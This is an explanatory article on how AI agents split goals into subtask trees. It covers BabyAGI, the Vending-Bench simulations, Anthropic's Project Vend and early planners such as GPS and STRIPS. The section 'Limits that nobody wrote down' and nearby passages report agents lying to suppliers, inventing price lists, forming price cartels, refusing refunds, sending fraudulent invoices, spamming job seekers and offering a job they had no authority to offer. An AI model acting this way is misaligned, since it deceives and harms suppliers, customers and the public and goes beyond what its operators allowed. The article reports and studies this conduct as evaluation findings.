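# How AI agents break a goal into subtasks, and why choosing the right sub-question is hard

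## What a task tree is and which choices go into it

Task decomposition means replacing a goal or task with smaller ones that should together achieve it. People do it when they plan a wedding or a construction project, and computer scientists have written programs that do it since at least the 1970s. Language models have changed the problem because they can take a broad instruction in plain English and act on it for hours. A model told to make money has to work out what to do first, and if it divides the goal badly, it can fail even if it does every part well.

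### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To let it act, developers wrap it in a program called the harness, which connects it to tools such as a web search, a payment account or a command line. The model and the harness together make up an agent. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) repeats a common short definition from the programmer Simon Willison, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

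In the version of the loop described in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), the harness starts a history that contains only the task and sends it to the model with a list of the available tools. If the model's reply requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the history and sends the updated history back to the model. Otherwise, the loop ends and the reply counts as the final answer.

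This procedure has no planning step. Any division of the task happens in the text that the model writes or in extra software around the loop. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), distinguishes workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps beforehand, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. In an agent, the model therefore also has to work out how to divide the task.

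The history cannot grow forever because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at once. This is one practical reason to split up work. Some harnesses can start a second agent, called a subagent, which does one piece of the job and usually has its own context window. *SkVM* (2026) notes that some harnesses run several subagents at the same time, while others can only do one thing at a time. The agent that splits the work, assigns the pieces and combines the results is called the orchestrator. A single agent can also do all of this alone, in which case the pieces are items on its to-do list.

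### A tree for making money

Suppose someone gives an agent a thousand dollars and tells it to make money. (Developers have set real agents goals of this kind, and some of the agents lost money.) The agent could sell goods, do freelance work or trade shares. Say it picks selling goods. It then needs a product, a shop and some sales:

- Make money (one of these)
  - Sell goods (all of these)
    - Choose a product and a supplier
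    - Set up a shop page that takes payments
    - Buy the stock and sell it
  - Do freelance work
  - Trade shares

This is a small task tree, with the goal at the top, its subtasks below it, and so on down. The tasks at the bottom, which the agent carries out without splitting them further, are called leaves. "Buy the stock and sell it" is too big to be a leaf, but "send the supplier an order for 200 water bottles" is small enough. Once the leaves are done, the agent has to combine their results into a result for the task above, a step called recomposition.

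The branches under "make money" are alternatives, while the branches under "sell goods" are joint parts. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (Lobo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a web-browsing agent built on this distinction. Its tree has OR nodes, which succeed as soon as any one child succeeds, and AND nodes, which succeed only if every child does. An agent that treats the alternatives as joint parts will spread its thousand dollars over a shop, a freelance profile and a brokerage account. If it instead treats the joint parts as alternatives, it will finish a shop page and have nothing to sell. Running a shop and freelancing are not logically exclusive, but limited money and time force the agent to choose.

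The joint parts also depend on one another, and the tree alone does not show how. The agent can build the shop page while it looks for a supplier, but it cannot sell anything until it has both. Lobo and colleagues handle this by ordering the children of an AND node where order matters. *EffGen* (2026), a system for small models, draws an arrow from each subtask to any other that needs its output. Subtasks without arrows between them can run at the same time, while those linked in a chain must run one by one.

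Some subtasks depend on each other regardless of their order. The stock and the advertising draw on the same thousand dollars, so spending more on one leaves less for the other.

### The same goal has many trees

A goal is a state of the world that somebody wants, and a task is a procedure. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) gives the example of having a confirmed ticket from Atlanta to San Francisco for under $400, which is a goal. Searching for flights, applying a coupon and checking out are subtasks that may achieve it. The same distinction applies lower in the tree, where "there is stock in the storeroom" is a subgoal, a state to reach on the way, and "order stock" is a subtask.

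The distinction between goals and tasks is older than language models. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994) illustrate it in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* with the example of a house. Buying a house achieves the goal of having one, but it does not accomplish the task of building one. Some tasks, such as making a round trip to New York, hardly correspond to a goal at all, because the traveller ends up where he started.

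By a strict standard, "make money" is not quite a goal either. *iStar 2.0 Language Guide* (Dalpiaz, Franch and Horkoff, 2016), a manual for diagramming the aims of people and organisations, reserves the word "goal" for states with clear-cut criteria of achievement. It classes yearly profit as a "quality", an attribute that somebody wants at some level, perhaps a vague one. "Have $1,200 in the account on 31 March" is a goal in this sense, but "make money" leaves open how much, by when and at what risk. The agent will have to fill these in before it can compare task trees.

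A goal specifies an outcome but not how to reach it, so one goal can have many task trees. Erol and colleagues use "method" to mean one way of accomplishing a task that no single action can accomplish, and a task may have any number of methods. A trip to New York, for example, can be made by plane, car or train. Each method has its own subtasks, and most of these also have several methods.

The numbers grow quickly. Suppose there are three ways to do every task and each way consists of three subtasks. Let *T*(*d*) be the number of complete trees after *d* rounds of splitting. With no splitting there is just one, so *T*(0) = 1. Otherwise the agent picks one of three ways and then needs a complete smaller tree for each of its three subtasks, which gives

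*T*(*d*) = 3 × *T*(*d*−1)³

For one, two and three rounds, this comes to 3, 81 and 1,594,323. A fourth round raises it to about 1.2 × 10¹⁹. The three-round tree is small, with 27 leaves, about as many as a modest to-do list has items. Its total is 3¹³ because it contains only 13 choices, each between three options.

An agent can try only a handful of these. If testing one way of running a shop takes a week, testing them all would take about 30,000 years, and each test costs money and changes the market for the next. The problem is also harder than the formula suggests, because a real agent has to come up with the options itself instead of choosing from a given three, and it may never think of the best one.

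In the example, an agent that could judge each choice separately would have only 273 distinct ways of doing something to compare (3 at the top, 27 in the middle and 243 at the bottom), which is manageable. But this works only if the best way to do one subtask doesn't depend on how the agent does the others. In a shop it usually does, since buying stock in bulk may be cheapest but may leave no cash for advertising.

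Another shortcut is to reject or accept a branch before working out its details. Lascarides points out in *Planning and acting in the real world*, a University of Edinburgh lecture, that simple search methods cannot do this because they must refine a plan down to basic actions before they can tell whether it works. That much detail is often unnecessary. For example, someone who plans to drive to the airport car park and take the shuttle can tell that the plan is sound without knowing the exact route.

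Lascarides describes a remedy that puts two bounds on what a high-level action could lead to. The optimistic bound includes every outcome that any way of carrying out the action might produce. If the goal is not among them, the planner can drop the action and everything below it. The pessimistic bound includes only the effects that all the ways have in common. If these achieve the goal, the planner can commit to the action without looking further, as with driving to the airport, where every way of doing it gets you there. If only the optimistic bound includes the goal, the planner has to refine the action to find out whether it works. The bounds therefore help little with a goal like making money, since some ways of selling goods, freelancing or trading make a profit and many do not.

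### Why finished leaves prove little

An agent cannot feasibly try every tree, and it cannot conclude that the tree it did try was a good one just because it carried out all the leaves successfully.

Each split contains a claim about the world, namely that achieving the parts will achieve the whole. Engineers who design safety-critical software write the claim down. In the method that *SysML/KAOS Domain Models and B System Specifications* (2018) describes, splitting a goal *G* into *G*₁ and *G*₂ creates an obligation to prove

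(*G*₁-Post ∧ *G*₂-Post) ⇒ *G*-Post

where "Post" stands for what is true once a goal has been met. Until somebody supplies the proof, two finished subgoals are two finished subgoals and no more.

Sharfuddin and Breaux (2024), in *Language models are robotic planners*, borrow a related distinction for plans that language models write. A refinement is complete if it includes every subgoal the parent needs, and incomplete otherwise. One of their examples, opening a bathroom window, splits into walking to the bathroom, walking to the window, finding it and opening it, which is clearly complete. But the model's own label is weak evidence of completeness, because the prompt shows it a sample plan marked "complete" and it then marks its own plan the same way.

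In the shop example, suppose the agent chooses a product, gets the page working and sells all 200 bottles, so every leaf succeeds. If the price did not cover the shipping, the agent has still lost money, because no subtask kept the price above the full cost. If it made $50 instead, the tree was of some use, but the agent still doesn't know whether freelancing would have brought in $500.

The agent might also make plenty of money in a way its owner would never have accepted, such as selling his furniture. Erol and colleagues give a milder example. A planning program considers driving as a way to get a traveller to New York, but the traveller has no driver's licence. Learning to drive would solve the problem, but the program's user may well find that unacceptable, and the formalism lets her rule it out when she writes the methods. People who instruct an agent rarely write down such limits.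 The original intent is what they wanted, including the limits they did not state, and a tree can satisfy every word of the instruction without satisfying that intent.

### Five decisions

Building any task tree requires five choices: whether to split a task at all, where to split it, what to tell whoever does each piece, when to stop, and how to combine the results.

Splitting a task adds work, because each piece needs instructions and the results have to be combined. EffGen estimates how complex a task is and splits it only if the estimate is above a threshold. Complexity is hard to estimate, partly because a task with a short name can look small. For example, Erol and colleagues illustrate their diagrams with a trip to Las Vegas that includes the task "Get rich" between the journeys there and back.

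How an agent splits a task determines how much the subtasks depend on each other. The agent with the shop could split the work by stage, with one subagent for buying and another for selling, but then the seller could not set a price until the buyer reported what the stock cost. It could also split the work by product, with one subagent for bottles and another for lamps. Each could then set its own prices, but both would draw on the same thousand dollars. *AdaptOrch* (2026) requires the model that splits the task to state which inputs each subtask needs from the others and how closely it is tied to them, on a scale from "none" to "critical", so the model at least has to consider these dependencies.

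A subagent with its own context window starts with little beyond its brief, the written instructions from the orchestrator. Dalpiaz and colleagues distinguish between a goal, which the recipient is free to choose how to reach, and a task, which the recipient should carry out in the prescribed way. If the brief is "Get us stock that will sell within a month", the subagent can buy something else when it notices that nobody wants water bottles. "Order 200 water bottles" rules that out, though it is much easier to check afterwards. Either brief can fail if it leaves out something the subagent needs, such as the budget.

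The basic loop ends when the model stops calling tools, so by default the model decides when it has finished. Anthropic mentions a maximum number of rounds as a common safeguard. Unlike a recipe search, making money has no natural end, and an agent can always look into one more supplier. At that point, it needs a sub-question whose answer could change what it does next. "Will people here pay $15 for a bottle?" is one, if a "no" would make it choose another product. "How large is the world market for bottles?" probably is not, although the answer is easier to find and looks good in a report.

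Combining the results is trivial when they can be added together, like the revenue from two products. It is harder when two subagents each return a sensible plan that uses the whole budget. Both followed their instructions, but the orchestrator has to drop one plan, shrink both, or divide the work differently.

### Planning first or splitting on the way

An agent can make these choices before it acts or while it acts. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the two approaches decomposition-first and interleaved. A decomposition-first agent writes out all the subtasks and then carries them out. An interleaved agent generates one subtask, carries it out and looks at the result before deciding on the next.

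Somebody can read a full plan before the agent spends any money. Many coding agents offer a "plan mode" for this, which *Coding or Cheating?* describes as letting the agent inspect the files but not change them. A full plan also shows which pieces can run at the same time. But the agent writes the plan when it knows least, so the part about selling rests on guesses about a supplier the agent has not yet contacted.

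An agent that splits the goal as it works can base each new subtask on results instead of guesses. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper about robots, allows exactly one tool call per turn, on the grounds that the consequences of physical actions are hard to predict. But each step also commits the agent a little further. Once it has bought 200 bottles, for example, the next subtasks it thinks of will tend to involve bottles.

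Lobo and colleagues combine the two. Their software keeps an explicit tree, which the model expands one node at a time, so nobody has to write the splitting rules by hand, as older planning programs required. In their example, an agent must find a vegan chocolate brownie recipe rated at least four. The model splits this into three parts that must all succeed: search, select a recipe, and note it down. The second part becomes a choice between two recipes. The first meets the requirements, so the agent never opens the other. Had both failed, the software would have deleted the step of noting the recipe down, since there would be nothing to note, and passed the failure up to the top of the tree. The model could then have proposed new parts there, within a fixed limit on repairs.

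This kind of repair begins only when a failure is detected. Lobo and colleagues therefore have the model check every joint node against its own objective once all the children have succeeded. This would catch a missing part if the model can tell that the objective is unmet. It can do so for a recipe by reading the rating on the page, but it may not be able to do so in time for a shop, because the returns and the shipping bill may arrive weeks after the last bottle has sold.

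## Agents told to make money

Programmers began giving language models open-ended goals in the spring of 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4. AutoGPT, a free program by the developer Toran Bruce Richards, was described as a program that "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth". Around the same time, the investor Yohei Nakajima published BabyAGI, a short Python script that could take any goal. BabyAGI is the simpler program, and its weaknesses are easy to trace to specific lines in its instructions.

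### BabyAGI's loop

The user gives BabyAGI an objective and a first task, which by default was "Develop a task list". The script then repeats three steps:

1. It takes the first task off the list and sends it to the model, along with the objective and the names of a few related earlier tasks. Whatever the model writes back counts as the result.
2. It sends the model this result and the tasks still waiting. The model writes new tasks, and the script adds them to the list.
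3. It sends the model the whole list, and the model puts it in a new order.

LangChain, a library for building programs on top of language models, published a sample run of its own version. The objective was to write that day's weather report for San Francisco. For its first task, the model wrote a short, sensible to-do list. The script then had it create new tasks, and it added separate checks of the temperature, humidity and wind, plus forecasts for weeks ahead, which a report about one day does not need. Given the task of checking the temperature, the model replied that it would do so. It had no way to check, but the script recorded the reply as a result and went on to the UV index. The run then reached the three-task limit LangChain had set and ended without a weather report.

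The list grew because each round removed one task and could add several, and the instructions for reordering the list prohibited removing any. If every result leads to three new tasks, the list grows by two per round, so a list that starts with one task has 101 after 50 rounds. Finished tasks also reappeared on the list. The instructions for creating tasks told the model to avoid overlap with unfinished tasks but did not include the finished ones.

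A bigger problem was that the original script could only produce text. It could write "I have contacted the supplier" without having an email account, and it had no way to check whether the supplier had been contacted. No step compared the results with the objective either, so the loop ran until the user stopped it. AutoGPT could search the web, save files and run code, but its users still often found it repeating steps, such as searches it had already made.

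### A simulated vending machine

Running a shop gives an agent some of the missing feedback, since sales and a bank balance come from outside the model. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts agents in charge of a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which tests AI systems.

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine, so it would run out of money in 250 days if it did nothing. It can search the web, email wholesalers, check its balance and storeroom, and keep notes. For physical work it sends instructions to a subagent, which can stock the machine, collect the cash and set prices. Another model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the price, the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety on offer. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages. The score is the agent's net worth at the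 end, with unsold stock valued at its wholesale price.

Backlund and Petersson chose a business in which every subtask is very simple, to test whether an agent can keep the subtasks coordinated for months. The harness is the basic loop with notes added and no planning software, so the model has to make any task tree itself.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, ended with $2,218 on average over five runs. A human volunteer who had never seen the task ended with $844 after five hours. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with, and every model failed in some runs. The volunteer made only one attempt, so human and model reliability cannot be compared. The volunteer did think bankruptcy was very unlikely, even over many attempts.

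Most of the collapses began when the agents misjudged whether an order had arrived. The wholesaler's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agents assumed the goods had been delivered, though they might arrive later in the day. The agents told the subagent to stock the goods and it reported an error, which a person would have handled by checking the storeroom again that evening.

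In its shortest run, Sonnet concluded instead that the business was failing. It searched for a support team that did not exist, declared the business closed, and, when the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, emailed the FBI about an "automated cyber financial crime". In another run, it blamed its poor sales on the location, when the real problem was that it had not worked out how to stock the machine. It looked into permits for a new spot, tried to get a tax number and set up meetings about other locations. These subtasks would be reasonable for a business that needed to move, but they followed from a wrong diagnosis that the agent could have corrected by checking the machine.

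In its best run, Sonnet tracked each product's remaining stock and daily sales, and noticed that sales rose at weekends. It also asked its subagent what it had done, while other models mostly assigned the subagent a job without following up. Even so, Sonnet kept ordering new goods when it could have restocked from its own storeroom. GPT-4o mini sold more items than the human (473 against 344 on average) but priced them so low that it ended with only $582.

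The evidence suggests that forgetting doesn't fully explain why sales stopped, even though the agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens (pieces of words) of its history. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and across nine models the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. When Backlund and Petersson varied the memory of GPT-4o mini, the agents with more memory did worse.

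### A harder simulated year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* keeps the $500 and the daily fee but runs for a simulated year, in which the fees come to $730. Some suppliers now overcharge or try a bait and switch. Deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The agent gets better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row.

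The score is now only the bank balance, so stock left over on the last day adds nothing to the score. Keeping the storeroom full is a good subgoal for most of the year but not in the final weeks, so an agent has to revise its tree of subgoals even if nothing goes wrong.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest average on the leaderboard, at $15,515. In Andon Labs' September 2026 post *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol came second with $14,428. A run cost $104 in model fees with Sol and $810 with Astra, and the score does not subtract these fees. According to *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. Astra makes about a quarter of that estimate, which no person has earned in the simulation.

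Andon Labs finds that the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and buy at good prices, by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers.

*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as Opus 4.7 had, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high as its predecessor negotiated, and it often left its vending machine mostly empty. Any one of these faults could have caused a low final balance. For this reason, *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a newer vending benchmark, argues that one can learn little from final outcomes about why an agent succeeds or fails.

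### A real shop in an office

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes the central instruction: "Your task is to generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products". Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

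Claudius was good at subtasks that people gave it. When an employee asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. When another suggested taking pre-orders for unusual items, it set up a "Custom Concierge" service. It also monitored its stock and reordered products that ran low, but the shop still lost money.

Claudius lost money and missed profits mostly because there were questions it didn't ask, or asked too late. The simplest was what an item cost. After one employee half-jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without doing any research and sold cubes for less than it had paid. Its steepest loss came from buying a large number of them.

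Claudius was no better at considering what a customer would pay. When somebody offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased the price of citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95.

Claudius misjudged demand when it charged $3 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and it did not change course after a customer pointed this out. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers, so it was cutting the price for nearly everyone. With that discount, an item that costs $4 and normally sells for $5 loses 25 cents instead of making a dollar. When an employee raised the problem, Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again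 within days.

Claudius could have found the answers to these questions with a web search or in the chat. It didn't need a clever method for measuring what an answer is worth, a topic covered in a later section. But it mostly worked on what customers asked for, and customers don't ask a shop to check its margins. Anthropic suspects that Claudius was too willing to please customers because it had been trained as a helpful assistant.

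### New tools, procedures and a manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5). Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item in stock. It also got a web browser for comparing suppliers, a database of customers and orders, reminders, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

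Anthropic counts requiring Claudius to follow procedures among the changes that helped most. When someone requested a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, which were more realistic. Anthropic had in effect made "find out the cost" a subtask of every sale, so Claudius no longer had to identify that subtask itself.

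The company also added a manager agent called Seymour Cash to put more pressure on Claudius and stop it giving money away. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius had to report back to it.

Claudius could meet either target without making a profit. It could sell 100 items below cost, or avoid loss-making sales by selling nothing. If it meets both targets, it earns something on each item, but those earnings may not cover refunds and other costs.

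After Cash, the manager agent, arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. These give up the whole price of an item, while a discount gives up only part of it. Cash approved roughly eight in nine of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently and turned down more than a hundred. On some nights the two agents drifted into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started to make money despite Cash's management.

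A manager can't catch mistakes it would make itself, and Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius. Anthropic had more success with Clothius, an agent that designed and ordered custom T-shirts, hats and other merchandise, many of which made a decent profit. The company thinks the clear separation of roles was part of the reason. Clothius took over a whole line of business from Claudius, while Cash supervised work that Claudius still had to do.

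### When the agent also picks the business

In all these shops, someone else had already made the top-level choice of how to make money, so the agent did not have to decide between selling drinks, freelancing and trading shares. Agents that did have to make that choice have done much worse.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports on seven agents that each got $300, a computer and the instruction to "make as much money as possible". After 72 hours their combined revenue was zero. They had spent about $360 on real transactions, and running the models had cost another $2,800.

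One agent, based on the model Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that the providers blocked it. It then invoiced strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. Sending an invoice is a normal subtask in a service business, but the agent skipped the steps that come before it, finding a client and doing the work. Most of the other agents slept more than half the time, one for over 40 hours in a row.

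Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is a similar test in which agents come up with their own companies and run them in the real world. The test lasted 77 hours with $1,000 in starting capital, according to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries and so a weaker source. All fifteen businesses lost money, and together they made twelve sales. Same Day Funeral Programs lost the most, $503, despite finding two customers, while the smallest loss was $18, by a business that made no sales.

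Over three days, the agents that did least had the best financial results. Most human founders would also have little to show for three days' work, so the losses alone do not prove that the ideas were bad. But none of the agents could tell from a small loss whether to continue or try another branch, which is the problem described in the first section. An agent running a simulated vending machine can judge this more easily because it has customers from the day it stocks the machine.

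### Limits that nobody wrote down

*Vending-Bench 2* tells the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance at the end of one year". Taken literally, this makes fraud acceptable if it raises the balance. A shop owner who gave an employee the same instruction would assume that the employee would not lie to suppliers, cheat customers or fix prices. Several recent models have done all three in the simulation.

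Claude Opus 5.5 bought soda for $1.35 and asked its supplier for a discount, but the supplier refused. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's price list. To exclude memory errors, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

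In a version called the Arena, several competing agents run machines at the same location, can email each other, and get separate scores. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games there. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Claude Fable 5 also initiated price deals, and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes its reasoning: "It's technically collusion, which is risky, but the payoff could be significant". The model recognised the limit on collusion but weighed it against the profit, because its assigned goal was only to make money.

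One might expect the honest models to earn less. The results from Andon Labs do not show that:

| Model | Average balance after a year | Conduct that Andon Labs reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in every Arena game |
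| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

The most profitable model is also one of the honest ones. Lying can help, as when Opus 5.5 got a cheaper supplier by inventing a soda price, but a model that is good enough at the business evidently doesn't need to lie. Andon Labs also found no deception in Opus 4.8, which did badly for reasons other than its honesty, such as paying scammers.

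These are simulations, and they do not prove that a model would act the same way in a live business (TechRepublic, *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, 2026). A model might treat the exercise as a game that involves bluffing. The agents at Bottleneck Labs, however, dealt with real people. One of them, based on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a web forum and sent them so much spam that one recipient complained publicly.

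Writing limits into the goal would work for lying and price-fixing, which anyone can think of in advance, but Anthropic could hardly have included the rules that Claudius overlooked in Project Vend. During the project's second phase, an engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price agreed in advance. Claudius and its manager were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. On another occasion, an employee reported shoplifting, and Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the offer was well below California's minimum wage.

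A profit target does not always make an agent ruthless. Claudius was instructed to generate profits and warned that it could go bankrupt, yet it gave away a tungsten cube.

### What has improved since 2023

BabyAGI could not produce a weather report, but three years later agents can run a simulated business for a year at a profit. There is fairly good evidence that better models account for much of this improvement, because *Vending-Bench 2* gives every model the same task. On that test, Grok 4.3 scored $35 and Grok 4.7 scored $10,537. Andon Labs fitted a line to the successive record scores and found a gain of $822 a month.

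The gain is uneven, as Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 made only $5,422. More computation does not always help either. Opus 4.8 did much better when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from "Max" to "High".

The effect of tools and procedures is harder to isolate. During Project Vend, Anthropic changed the model, prompts, tools and staffing over the same months, and it says customers also grew tired of pressing for discounts. Anthropic credits the procedures and research tools, which fits the early mistakes, since an agent that can see the purchase price is less likely to sell below it. But its report doesn't compare the old model using the new tools with the new model using the old ones.

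The harness has become simpler in one respect. BabyAGI's script made the model write new tasks after every result, even when no more were needed. In *Vending-Bench*, the model can plan at any point and uses its other messages to act, and its tools return facts it did not write, such as that the storeroom is empty. This removes the forced growth of the task list and the imaginary results. It is unclear how much of the progress this change explains, because none of these developers report running a 2026 model in the 2023 script.

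People also did part of the work. Even in the second phase, Claudius could not make payments, so every purchase had to go through a human. Staff delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and, as with the onions, stepped in when a deal went wrong.

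## Early planning programs: subgoals that undo each other

Work on one subgoal can undo another, even when both are sensible. A shop needs both stock and cash, for example, but buying stock uses up cash. By the early 1970s, researchers had found the same problem in puzzles small enough to follow move by move.

### The General Problem Solver

The General Problem Solver (GPS) was one of the first programs to set its own subgoals. Newell, Shaw and Simon presented it at a conference in Paris in June 1959, and the magazine Computers and Automation (1959) printed their paper. They had asked college students to think aloud while solving logic problems, and they designed GPS to solve such problems the way the students did.

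GPS treats a problem as a matter of objects and operators. An operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. The program's main technique is means-ends analysis:

1. Compare what you have with what you want, and pick the most important difference.
2. Find an operator that reduces this difference.
3. If the operator has a precondition that does not yet hold, make that precondition the next subgoal and return to step 1. Otherwise, apply the operator and compare again.

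Newell, Shaw and Simon illustrate this with a parent who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between his current situation and his goal is distance, and a car reduces distance, but the car won't start. It needs a new battery, which a repair shop can fit. The shop doesn't know he needs one, so he has to telephone, which he can do immediately.

This is based on a rule they call the principle of subgoal reduction, which is to replace a goal with a set of easier goals. They admit the rule isn't self-evident and point out that no chess or checkers program of the time made essential use of it.

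GPS also needs information about which goals are easier. For logic problems, its programmers gave it twelve operators, six kinds of difference, a table showing which operators affect which differences, and a ranking of the differences by difficulty. For example, a variable missing from a formula ranks above variables in the wrong order. GPS works on the difficult differences first, even if this creates new, easier ones. The core of the program was general, but people had to supply this information again for each kind of problem. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes a version that had it for only two kinds: symbolic logic and a river-crossing puzzle about missionaries and cannibals.

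The ranking helps when one difference is clearly harder than another, but not when a goal has two parts of the same kind and achieving either one interferes with the other.

### Three blocks

The standard example of such a goal involves three toy blocks. Blocks A and B stand on a table, and C stands on A. The goal is to have A on B and B on C, which makes a tower with C at the bottom. The planner can put one block on another if both have clear tops, and it can clear a block by moving whatever is on it to the table.

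Gerald Sussman discussed the puzzle in 1973 in his description of HACKER, a program he had written, and it became known as the Sussman anomaly. Tate (1975), in *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, traces what happens when HACKER and an older program called STRIPS try to solve it. Both use means-ends analysis, and both start by assuming that they can achieve the subgoals one after the other. If they begin with "A on B", they end up with this plan:

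| Action | Stacks afterwards, from bottom to top |
|---|---|
| (Start) | A–C, B |
| Clear A | A, B, C |
| Put A on B | B–A, C |
| Clear B | A, B, C |
| Put B on C | A, C–B |
| Put A on B | C–B–A |

The second action achieves "A on B". But the planner cannot move B while A is on top of it, so the third action undoes the second.

Beginning with "B on C" is worse. Both blocks are clear, so the planner puts B on C immediately, leaving A at the bottom of a stack of three. To move A, the planner has to take off both of the others, undoing the subgoal it just achieved. If it then puts A on B, it has to take A off again to put B on C, and the plan takes six actions.

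The shortest plan has three:

1. Clear A.
2. Put B on C.
3. Put A on B.

Clearing A is a step towards "A on B", but the planner must achieve "B on C" before finishing that subgoal. A planner working only on "B on C" would not clear A first, because B and C are both free to move. Planning for each subgoal separately and joining the plans in either order therefore cannot produce this solution.

The list of subgoals is nevertheless correct. It passes the engineers' test from the first section, that achieving the parts must achieve the whole, because the goal consists of exactly these two parts. But the test only checks whether the goal holds once both parts are true at the same time, not whether a planner can achieve one part and keep it while working on the other. A list of subgoals can therefore be complete and contain nothing unnecessary, and still be a bad way to divide the work.

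STRIPS did not detect that it had undone a finished subgoal. HACKER kept a record of achieved subgoals and checked for actions that would undo them. When it found one, it reversed the order of the subgoals. When that order failed too, it let the action undo a finished subgoal and ended with the same five actions as STRIPS.

Tate's own program, INTERPLAN, made better use of the conflict. It also tried both orders and found that each broke a finished subgoal. In the second attempt, clearing A broke the subgoal, so INTERPLAN moved that step to the front of the plan and then found the three-action solution. Tate kept the assumption that subgoals are independent because it is often right and saves a great deal of searching. His program relies on it until a conflict proves it wrong, and then changes only the part of the plan involved.

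In the blocks puzzle, a bad division adds two extra actions, but the consequences are worse when the planner cannot undo its work. Tate mentions swapping the values in two registers of a computer. If a program copies the second value into the first register, the first value is lost unless the program saved it beforehand. Similarly, a shop that has spent all its cash on stock may not be able to return the stock for what it paid.

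Nau and a colleague at the University of Maryland later showed that conflicts like the one in this three-block problem are easy to handle with the right algorithm. Finding the shortest plan for a large number of blocks is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that always stays fast as the number grows, but these conflicts are not the source of that difficulty.

### Methods written by people

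From the mid-1970s, many planning programs relied on people to say how a task could be split. In this approach, hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, a primitive task is an action that the program can carry out directly, and a compound task needs splitting. For each compound task, people write the methods in advance, listing the subtasks and any conditions on them. Here is a small example for a trip:

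- Go to New York
  - Method 1: buy a plane ticket, get to the airport, board the plane
  - Method 2: rent a car, drive to New York
- Get to the airport
  - Method 1: call a taxi, ride to the airport
  - Method 2: walk to the bus stop, take the bus

The planner starts with "go to New York" and replaces it with the subtasks from one of the methods, such as the one for flying. "Get to the airport" is still compound, so the planner replaces that too, and continues until only primitive tasks are left. Then it looks for an order that satisfies all the conditions.

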